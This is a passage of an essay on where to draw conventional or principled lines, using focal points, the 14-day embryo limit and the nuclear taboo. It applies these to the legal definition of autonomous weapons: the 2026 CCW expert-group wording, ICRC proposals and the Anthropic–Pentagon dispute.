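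Lewis built on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling reported asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, but each person expects the other to think of it. An option that stands out in this way is a *focal point*.

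Schelling thought focal points also explain some of the limits that enemies observe in war. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although they had no detailed agreement not to. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas a limit that allowed some gas would have required them to settle how much, where and against whom.

There is no obvious place to set a limit on how long a munition may search for a target, since 40 minutes doesn't stand out from 35 or 45. A government can make a number stand out by writing it into law, but it still has to choose the number and persuade people to accept it.

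Lewis's account only partly fits limits on weapons. Nobody in Oberlin gained by breaking the convention, but an army may gain a great deal by using a weapon that its enemies have given up. It will hold back only if it expects bad consequences, such as punishment, retaliation in kind, or the collapse of a limit that also protects its own soldiers.

### What a misplaced line costs

A small calculation helps separate the value of having a line from the value of putting it in the best place. Suppose autonomy runs from 0 to 10, and permitting use up to level t produces benefits of 10t and harms of t², for a net value of 10t − t².

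| Highest level permitted | Net value |
|---|---|
| 0 (a complete ban) | 0 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 21 |
| 10 (no line) | 0 |

The best line is at 5. A line at t loses (t − 5)², so the loss is small near 5 and grows quickly further away. Moving the line to 4 or 6 loses only 1, while having no line loses all 25. A complete ban happens to lose the same amount as having no line.

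A clear line in a slightly worse place can work better than an unclear line in the best place. If half the users read a confusing limit of 5 as 3 and the other half read it as 7, the average value is 21, whereas a limit of 4 that everybody understands has a value of 24.

These results depend on several assumptions. The example puts autonomy on a single scale, though machines differ in several ways, including how long they act and over what area. It assumes that everyone uses as much autonomy as the rule permits and no more, and that without a rule they go to 10. It also assumes that harm rises smoothly. If two countries' automatic defences would start an uncontrolled battle at any level above 5.5, a line at 6 would be far worse than a line at 5, and there would be a principled reason to stop short of 5.5. Finally, the example adds up benefits and harms, so it cannot account for a wrong that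 no benefit could outweigh.

People may also disagree about the harms. Someone who thinks they are twice as great will calculate the value as 10t − 2t² and put the best line at 2.5, where it is worth 12.5. For them, a line at 5 is no better than a complete ban. But a line at 3 is worth 12 to this person and 21 to the more permissive one, so each gets most of the value they would get from their preferred line. Both therefore have good reason to accept 3, even though neither thinks it is ideal.

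### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise it on new fertility treatments. In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. In 1990 Parliament made doing so a crime. According to the country's fertility regulator, the HFEA, the limit comes earlier if the primitive streak, a band of cells that shows where the axis of the body will form, appears before then.

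The committee had biological reasons for setting the limit at about this point. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics, explains that the embryo can no longer split into twins after this stage, so some people take it to mark the start of an individual. The spinal cord and nervous system also haven't begun to develop, so the embryo can't suffer. But the concern about suffering would allow a later limit, because the embryo still can't feel when the streak appears.

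*When to create embryos or organoids for research* argues that neither of the main views about the moral status of embryos supports a line at 14 days. If an embryo has full moral status because it is human or could become a person, it has this status from the start, and creating embryos for research is wrong at any age. If moral status depends on what the embryo can already do, a 14-day limit is far too cautious.

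This is a serious objection to 14 days as a principled line. But Parliament had members who held each view, and the limit gave both groups part of what they wanted, as the line at 3 did in the calculation. Those who opposed all embryo research still had reason to prefer 14 days to no limit, though many continued to oppose the law.

Warnock (2017) later wrote that the committee chose a number of days over a stage of development because embryos grow at different speeds. A scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have claimed that it was developing slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and inspectors can check written records. The Act's reference to the primitive streak doesn't create this problem, because it can only shorten the limit and a scientist with a slow embryo still has to stop on day 14.

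She accepted that the limit was partly arbitrary. The committee could have chosen a slightly different number, though it didn't draw 14 "out of a hat". In an interview quoted by BioEdge, she said that the law got through Parliament only because it named a definite number of days.

Other countries followed, and by 2017 more than a dozen had put the limit into law, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017). Scientists obeyed it, which was easy for a long time. Warnock says that until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most had lasted only three to five. That year, researchers reached about 13 days and then destroyed the embryos to stay within the limit. *The beginning of becoming a human* finds that every published report of such work since then has stated when the researchers stopped, and that at least one article a year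 has proposed moving the limit.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research changed its guidelines, which many scientists follow even where no law applies. As *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes, the 2016 version had an explicit 14-day limit. The new version called for public discussion about allowing longer experiments. If the public broadly supported them and the law allowed them, a specialised committee could decide whether a particular project was justified.

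The HFEA went further in 2024 and recommended that Britain extend its limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). This limit also has a visible marker, since the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed by about that time. Briefly's *Human embryo research* describes its closure as a clear cut-off.

In December 2026, after consulting a citizens' summit of 110 people, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, as the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension* reports. The legal limit in Britain is still 14 days. One body proposed 28 days and the other 30, which fits the view that the line could be drawn in several places about equally well.

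Warnock believed scientists who told her that even two or three more days would teach them a surprising amount, but she wanted to wait because she feared that reopening the law would give opponents of embryo research a chance to undo it. She also thought that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. The case for two or three more days is also a sorites step, because once the limit was 17 days, scientists could make the same case for 20. Moving to 28 or 30 days in a single change, with a public debate and a new biological marker, makes it harder to argue for the next extension in the same way.

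A newer difficulty comes from embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate parts of an embryo's development. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* praises the simplicity of the 14-day rule but explains that a count of days doesn't work for all such models, because they can skip stages, including fertilisation, and don't always develop at a predictable speed. Age was a convenient stand-in for development while every embryo began the same way. A limit on a weapon's flight time could fail for a similar reason. It stands in for how much the weapon can search, but a faster aircraft or a better sensor could search the same area in much less time.

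### The line between nuclear and conventional weapons

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless governments drastically cut their stockpiles. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) asked why no one had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Part of his answer was that "it is simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different."

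Explosive power alone does not explain the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Most nuclear weapons are vastly more destructive than any conventional bomb, but the smallest are not. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. The Davy Crockett, a launcher that American soldiers received in 1961, fired a nuclear warhead equivalent to about 20 tons. Russia claims 44 tons for a conventional bomb that it tested in 2007. A limit on explosive power that allowed the Russian bomb would also allow the Davy Crockett, but governments have never drawn the line that way.

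John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told colleagues in 1953 that they should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon and pointed out that no nation had used one against another nation for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling noticed that Johnson was treating those years as an investment, which the use of even a small nuclear weapon would have thrown away.

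Schelling's argument for the line also relies on focal points. Zero is the one quantity that everyone can recognise as a limit without negotiation, whereas an army that has used a 20-ton warhead has no obvious reason to refuse one of 40 or 80 tons.

Critics used this argument against the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill people with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. They feared that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed comparatively limited, and that its use would weaken the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. The bomb did not go into production under President Carter.

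It is hard to know how much of the restraint comes from the convention. Fear of retaliation gave the United States and the Soviet Union another reason not to attack each other. Schelling therefore puts more weight on wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as the American wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Even in those wars, the governments may have lacked suitable targets or worried about their allies.

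Schelling's best evidence is the reaction to a 1970s proposal by engineers to explode tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for power stations. He saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously, without feeling any need to give reasons. Fear of retaliation can't explain this, since the bombs weren't meant for an enemy. The case also shows a drawback of the convention, which may rule out harmless and even useful explosions.

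A nuclear explosion differs physically from any other, so the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research, falls at a sharp natural boundary. The physical difference doesn't by itself make a moral difference, because a nuclear depth charge that sinks a submarine far from land may harm fewer bystanders than an ordinary air raid. The argument for respecting the boundary even in that case is that people can recognise it and have long respected it.

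A limit on autonomous weapons would lack two advantages of the convention against using nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect the radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion, but the wreckage of a drone may look the same whether a pilot or a program chose its target. There is also no unbroken record of restraint to protect, because landmines and automatic naval guns have long been in use. A government that wanted a convention against machines choosing human targets would have to start one, probably by law, and wait for people to rely on it.

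### When a line comes under pressure

Conventional lines don't protect anyone if they are moved whenever they start to restrict people. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, suspects that the 14-day limit on embryo research was never a real moral constraint. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, she points out that it hardly restricted scientists at first, and that they began asking for an extension when it seemed they would soon be able to grow embryos past it.

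Lines don't always move once they start to constrain people. When Parliament debated the 14-day limit in 1990, critics predicted that scientists would come to ignore it, but scientists have continued to obey it while asking for a different law. The line against using nuclear weapons held under much greater pressure. American generals considered using atomic bombs when the French were losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and Soviet leaders accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan without using any. But a limit of zero has an advantage over a number such as 14, because nobody can propose raising it by only one or two.

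Exceptions that few people would object to may weaken a conventional line more than exceptions made in emergencies. Schelling writes that Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to use atomic bombs at Dien Bien Phu partly to make such weapons internationally acceptable. A strike on an invasion fleet, with no civilians nearby, would have served that purpose even better. People who want to preserve a convention against a weapon may therefore have to oppose a use of it that they would otherwise find hard to criticise.

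Another worry is that people will crowd just below a line. In the calculation above, this does no harm, since 5 is the best limit for people who go right up to it. It does harm when people can obey a limit while defeating its purpose. Schelling writes that during the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids would start from North Korea. Chinese aircraft coming from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Similarly, an arms maker could add a button for a human to press without changing anything else about the weapon.

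Crowding isn't inevitable, though. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, argues that the 14-day limit discourages scientists from projects that come close to it, because permission and funding are harder to get. If she is right, the limit has the opposite fault of deterring research that the law allows. Which fault is more likely depends on what people stand to gain or lose. A scientist who miscounts the days may face prosecution, while an arms maker whose product stays just within a definition may win a contract.

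Conventionalism also can't show that crossing a line is wrong in itself. Driving on the left is wrong in France only because everyone else drives on the right. Similarly, if the limit on a munition's search is 40 minutes, a 41-minute search isn't a new kind of wrong. A conventional line supports a different rule for the machines beyond it, but doesn't establish that they are morally distinct in any other sense.

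Crossing the line can still be wrong because of the convention. A driver on the wrong side endangers people who relied on the rule, and a country that used one small nuclear weapon would weaken a limit that protects everyone. It is harder to explain this way why secret violations are wrong. If a scientist kept an embryo for 15 days and nobody found out, public trust would survive. The scientist would still be acting unfairly by benefiting from a system that depends on restraint while not exercising it. But opponents of embryo research have a much more serious wrong in mind than this unfairness, and people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity will find a conventional line equally inadequate.

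A convention may still bind only those who accept it. Schelling worried that Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group might not share the inhibition against nuclear weapons. He found some comfort in the Soviet example. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet their government spent heavily on aircraft that could drop ordinary bombs. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. He concluded that a country can take part in a convention while refusing to admit it.

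How much it matters if a country rejects a line depends on what the line is for. If one country allowed research on 30-day embryos, Britain could still keep the limits its citizens wanted. But if one army stopped requiring human approval for attacks and won battles as a result, its enemies would find it much harder to keep that requirement. A weapons convention therefore needs wider acceptance than a research limit, at least among countries that might fight each other.

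### Bright-line rules and vague standards

Legislators can choose whether to draw a precise line. A bright-line rule, such as "Drive no faster than 30 miles per hour," settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed," leaves drivers and later the courts to judge each case. The rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving.

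The earlier calculation can also compare a fixed rule with a standard. Suppose the best level of autonomy is 4 over a city and 6 over the open sea, and that missing the best level by d produces a loss of d². A single rule of 5 loses 1 in both places. A standard such as "no more autonomy than the surroundings safely allow" loses nothing if commanders judge perfectly, but loses 4 if they misjudge by two levels. The standard is better only if their errors are usually smaller than one level. Because commanders want to win, their errors will probably tend toward whatever helps them do so.

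In 2021 the stem-cell guidelines moved from a rule toward a standard, since a committee would now judge whether each longer experiment was justified. This approach is also sensible for embryo models, for which a count of days often means little. It requires committees that the public trusts, and that trust may be hard to win. Warnock warned that suspicion of scientists goes very deep, perhaps especially in Parliament.

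The best-known standard in the weapons debate is that humans should keep "meaningful human control". Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, notes that almost everyone supports this standard but there is no agreement on what it requires. One state might insist on a human in the loop, another might accept a human on the loop, and a third might count the original programming as control.

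Crootof thinks this vagueness can be useful. International law depends on consent, and states often find it easier to accept a general principle first and settle its meaning later. They agreed that everyone has a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A vague standard can also rule out extreme cases immediately and adapt to weapons nobody has yet imagined. The law of war already contains such standards, including the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

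The history of landmines shows that a vague standard of this kind can be a step toward a bright-line rule. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they are indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, are not indiscriminate. The rule against indiscriminate weapons gave campaigners an argument but couldn't settle the dispute, and in 1997 many governments adopted a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright.

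Vague wording can delay agreement on a clear line. Diplomats can all endorse the phrase "meaningful human control," but it gives armies no focal point because they can't tell from it where their enemies will stop. Crootof expects state practice to clarify the phrase's meaning. But if navies keep treating a six-second veto as enough, practice could settle on a meaning that hardly restricts anyone.

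She does set one limit, which is that states must not interpret the phrase in a way that weakens existing duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions. She mainly criticises a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour restrictions. It would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Nobody can call off a bullet or a thrown rock, so the proposal would forbid many weapons that armies have always used. It might also lead a commander to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided missile would put fewer people at risk.

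These are good reasons to reject the 2014 proposal as a test for every attack. Crootof goes further, holding that states must reject any definition that puts human control first even when this increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. This makes control valuable only as a way of reducing harm. People who believe that a human owes some thought to anyone about to die would accept a little more risk to ensure it, and she doesn't explain why they are mistaken. Under her limit, "meaningful human control" could never justify choosing a weapon under close human control over an autonomous one that was even slightly safer, so the phrase would have no effect in the cases where the two sides most disagree.

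## Target selection as the legal line for weapons

Governments disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, but they have come closer to agreeing on the narrower question of whether a person or the machine selects the target. Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon system depend on this distinction. On 4 September 2026, after three years of argument over a few words, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a description based on it by consensus. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified.

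### From "how autonomous" to "which functions"

Weapons automate many tasks that hardly anyone objects to, including navigation, flight control and checking themselves for faults. A cruise missile that plans its own route may be more sophisticated than a Harpy, but the person who fires it at a chosen bunker has decided what it will hit. The American think tank CNAS (2015) therefore argued that the difference lies in the task a weapon performs rather than its intelligence. Swiss diplomats made the same point to the expert group in 2018.

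The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) introduced the term *critical functions* in 2014 for the tasks whose automation raises legal or ethical concerns. As Sari recounts, its first list consisted of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it cut the list to selecting and attacking, but defined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and a United Nations special rapporteur have also singled out selecting and engaging targets.

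Asking whether a human picked what a weapon hit, instead of how autonomous the weapon is, weakens the sorites argument. People can often answer that question, even though nobody can say at what point a weapon becomes "very autonomous". In the series, the answer changes between steps 4 and 5.

### Three official wordings

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An earlier version of the directive, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, expressly classed weapons as autonomous even if a human supervised them and could override them, so having a sailor watch the Phalanx doesn't make it semi-autonomous.

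The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a similar definition but describes the mechanism. After a human activates the weapon, its sensors take in information such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon applies force when this information matches a "generalized target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't choose what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, and probably won't know these things in advance. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already defined.

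The expert group's version, in paragraph 25 of its report, covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, and must do so without intervention by its human operator. Sari discusses the report in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

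### "And" or "or"

The three verbs in paragraph 25 caused most of the disagreement. If a weapon must perform all three functions by itself to count as autonomous, fewer weapons qualify than if one or two are enough. In 2019 the group had agreed on "identification, selection or engagement". A November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target.

The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025) records that in March 2025 Israel asked the group to delete "or". Israel pointed out that many ordinary homing missiles identify and engage a target by finding a signal and steering toward it, even though a human aimed them at that target. Such missiles have existed for decades, and Israel saw no real issue of autonomy in them. The ICRC wanted to keep "or" because it feared that "and" would exclude too much. By "identify", the ICRC meant drawing up a general target profile,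 which humans do before launch. If a weapon had to do this itself to count as autonomous, the Harpy would not qualify, because people compiled its library of hostile radar signatures.

Both fears were reasonable, because the two sides meant different things by "identify". Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's debates, from detecting that something is there to deciding that it is a lawful target. The chair removed the word in May 2025 on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. The word returned in December because some governments considered identification a separate stage.

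By then the ICRC had proposed a different meaning of "identify", under which a system identifies a target when it scans its surroundings and matches what it finds against a profile. The Harpy does this, so "and" would no longer exclude it. The group didn't adopt the definition, but the drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 included a sentence with much the same effect, under which a weapon could count as autonomous even though a human had set the characteristics of its possible targets.

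Supporters of "and" had appealed to the wording agreed in 2019, although it uses "or". Paragraph 25 nevertheless joins the three verbs with "and". A government could try to exclude a weapon from the description by having a human perform one of the functions in name only, such as approving every target the machine proposes.

### Selection as a series of narrowing steps

Sari thinks the argument over verbs rests on a mistake about what selecting a target involves. In NATO's procedure, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts find and study possible targets, and other staff check the intelligence. Reviewers formally assess whether each target is lawful, then commanders rank the remaining targets and approve a list. Finally, whoever carries out the attack must confirm that the object they are about to attack is the one on the list. Each stage removes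 some candidates. When a target appears unexpectedly, soldiers apply much the same tests more quickly.

A machine could in principle perform any of these stages. Sari thinks a weapon that performs all of them is unrealistic for now, because it would need the computing power and intelligence reports of a headquarters. Guided weapons aimed at a target that people have already chosen do none of the selecting. The weapons that matter legally fall between these two kinds, so we should ask which stages people have completed before launch and which they have left to the machine.

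The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter account by Sari, applies this to two Israeli weapons. Before a Harpy flies, humans have decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, listed their signatures, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds a specific radar, assesses the match, and attacks, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns what types of target look like and compares this with its camera images. Humans have still chosen the type, but the machine does more of the target selection because it relies on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones.

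This division matters under the law of war because anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari breaks this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher. A human who selects the vehicle can complete all four parts before firing, but if the weapon selects it, Sari argues, the machine has to do the last part after launch.

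The ICRC disagrees, holding that only humans can judge whether an attack is lawful and that the attack begins when they activate the weapon. In its view, they must therefore satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon could make, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful. Sari replies that at activation there is no particular target to judge. He thinks that if the law reserved every such judgement to humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

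Sari's reply is too strong for some cases. Suppose a navy has located every ship in a small stretch of sea, all of them are enemy warships, and nothing else can enter for the next ten minutes. A commander who launches a ten-minute search has already checked every possible target, without knowing which one the weapon will hit. But if the search lasts a day, a fishing boat may sail in, and Sari is then right that something has to keep checking after launch. The ICRC asks for strict limits on time and area because its position works only under them.

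Where those limits are impractical, Sari sees three options. The weapon can return control to a human before it attacks, which is slow. It can make the legal judgement itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current machines. Or it can call off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which is technically easiest but makes the weapon less useful.

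He concludes that the group should have returned to "select and engage", with "select" covering the whole narrowing process. A token human contribution to one stage would then not exempt a weapon. This is better than counting verbs, but it makes the line less sharp, because somebody has to judge whether an operator who approved a machine's proposal in a few seconds determined the target or only confirmed it.

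### "Operating together" and "capable of"

Early drafts described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sierra Leone objected that this could be read as requiring a single physical unit, which would exclude a network like the one in step 9. The June 2026 draft used "functionally integrated" instead. On 31 August the chair replaced this with simpler wording about components that operate together, and said the meaning was the same.

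Sari doubts that it is. An army designs a launcher to fire a missile, so the two are functionally integrated. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without the data. The station isn't functionally integrated with the battery, but the two could be said to operate together. In a large network, one sensor may find a target today and another sensor may find one tomorrow, so the combination that counts as the weapon may keep changing.

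The words "capable of" widen the description further. Read literally, they might make a sensor count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to one. Governments might then have to give the sensor the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires for new weapons. Sari isn't sure anyone intended this. India had proposed the narrower wording "designed to".

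A good reason to prefer capability to design is that, if only a weapon's usual operation counted, an army could take a loitering munition out of the description by ordering soldiers to approve each attack, and put it back by withdrawing the order.

Governments also disagreed about the reference to loss of life. Panama objected to earlier wording about "lethal force" because a civilian who loses a limb in an attack deserves protection as much as one who dies. Other governments insisted on it because the group's mandate covers *lethal* autonomous weapons. This part of the wording reflects the group's mandate more than any moral difference.

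### The missile with a wider search

The June 2026 draft included an exclusion meant to reassure governments that use homing missiles. The description would not cover a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets" for it. Sari wanted the group to keep this exclusion because he thought it drew the line exactly where the duty to verify does.

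The exclusion works well for steps 2 to 4 but is harder to apply at step 5, where Sari sees the missile as starting to fall into the in-between category. A pilot might fire it at one tank, at two tanks side by side, at a column of ten, or at whatever tanks are in a valley. The pilot clearly picked the target in the first case and clearly didn't in the last, but there is no obvious point where this changes.

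Diplomats argued about how to word this on 31 August, according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Bangladesh and several others preferred "group of specific targets". Their wording would require a human to choose every tank in a column. Bangladesh warned that the chair's wording would let the human choose a broad group and leave the weapon to pick individual targets within it. The chair kept the original wording, arguing that the alternative made the word "group" pointless.

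Ireland also raised the problem that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable an operator's original judgement about its targets becomes. To deal with weapons that lie dormant for long periods, the chair added a condition that the personnel must determine the moment of engagement. A missile that hits within a minute would probably meet this condition, but a munition that circles for hours before striking would not.

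The chair's text of 31 August therefore still contained the exclusion, in a narrower form. But the chair was still reconsidering paragraph 25 on 3 September, according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the paragraph's opening sentence changed again before the group adopted the report the next day. The 31 August wording is evidence of what the chair thought governments could accept, but the adopted clause may differ.

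The table below classifies four systems from the series under each of the three official wordings. The last column applies paragraph 25 and the exclusion as it stood on 31 August.

| System | US directive | ICRC | Expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a chosen radar (step 3) | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile with a widened search (step 5) | Depends on whether the operator selected a "specific target group" | Autonomous | Depends on the group and the timing |
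| Phalanx in automatic mode (step 6) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Probably autonomous, since it can shoot at crewed aircraft |
| Harpy (step 7) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The Harpy is the easier case because no human has determined the target, the group or the moment.

A system late in the series can still fall outside all three wordings. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares phone data, images and locations to suggest targets to analysts. Lawyers call this a decision-support system, not a weapon, because a human decision separates its suggestions from any attack. Such a system may do far more than a Harpy does to narrow down the possible targets. The legal line therefore addresses the danger of a machine choosing whom to attack, but does little to stop people from approving its choices without thinking.

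### Why the experts left out mines

The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones, because a sensor triggers the explosion without further human intervention. Governments in the expert group generally left them out, mainly because the same convention already has a protocol on mines and booby-traps, which the United States called a sound legal framework.

This is a sensible administrative reason for not negotiating about mines twice, but it doesn't establish that mines are morally different. Sari's point that a mine doesn't compare possible targets fits the ordinary meaning of "select", but a Harpy that finds only one radar doesn't compare targets either. Sari also says that a mine applies no criteria, but a mine that only goes off under a vehicle's weight applies a very crude criterion. If target selection matters because the people who deploy a weapon don't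 know what it will hit, the same concern applies to mines, and leaving them out is a convention.

### What the ICRC would ban and limit

Calling a weapon autonomous doesn't make it illegal. The ICRC wants a broad definition followed by two levels of rules. It would ban two kinds of weapon:

- autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain
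- autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A human would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene or switch them off in time. Some would also have to destroy or disable themselves.

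The limit on targets would allow only things that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A warship is much less likely to switch to civilian use.

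The ICRC similarly justifies the ban on targeting people by noting that a soldier may be wounded or surrender at any moment. This argument doesn't depend on dignity, so it would be weaker if machines could reliably recognise surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons. Better recognition wouldn't remove that danger and might make the weapons more attractive.

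In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft description of autonomous weapons "workable and principled", but objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. It proposed restoring that limit and banning weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase the convention's protocol also uses to define a mine.

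Many of the proposed limits match what armies already do. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons other than mines only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under supervision. This makes the limits easier to recognise and accept. The limits would therefore mainly prevent future uses, and the ICRC believes armies are already starting to loosen these constraints.

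### The review conference of November 2026

By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Russia was not among them. It told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Austria warned that another round of talks without a negotiating mandate would settle nothing.

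Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations at the review conference in November. ABC News reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

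Governments have therefore agreed on a description of autonomous weapons before agreeing on what armies may do with them. They can now debate the rules without first debating what the rules cover. The risk is that once a definition carries legal consequences, governments will have much stronger reasons to reopen the argument about groups of targets and moments of engagement.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

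A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense involved the same line. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied it to the department under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

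Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets, so the company drew its line at these critical functions. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and that proper safeguards didn't yet exist, not that the weapons were wrong in themselves. He wrote that they might be critical to national defence. The department said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier restricting lawful uses.

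Judging by these stated reasons, the two sides disagreed about who should draw the line, not about whether crossing it is a new kind of wrong. A restriction based on reliability should end once the models are reliable enough, but one based on dignity would remain.

### Which parts of the line are principled

A morally relevant difference begins where a machine starts to pick particular targets. Before attacking, people ought to find out what they are about to destroy and who is nearby. They can't do this for a target that nobody has picked yet, unless they have checked everything the weapon might hit. This also gives critics a partial answer to the comparison with artillery. A gunner may not know who is in the target area, but knows where and when the shell will land and can look for civilians before firing. Someone who launches a Harpy over a large area doesn't know where or when it will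 strike.

This difference justifies a separate rule for weapons that select their own targets, but it doesn't show that using one is wrong in itself. The boundary is also imprecise, because knowledge of what a weapon may hit declines gradually as the search gets longer and wider. A treaty could limit the search to ten minutes or fifteen, and the choice would be a convention, like the 14-day limit on embryo research. How many tanks make a "specific group" and how loosely the parts of a network may operate together are also matters of convention.

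The ICRC's proposed bans are also partly principled and partly conventional. There is good reason to forbid unpredictable weapons, but somebody has to decide how predictable a weapon must be. The ban on targeting people is much clearer, since it allows no such targeting at all. But a weapon that attacks tanks by itself also kills their crews, and nobody has considered those people individually either. The ban treats a soldier on foot differently from a soldier in a tank mainly because the one on foot is easier to confuse with a civilian and can surrender more easily. Those are good reasons for a cautious rule, but a person who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill would object to both attacks for the same reason.

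## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

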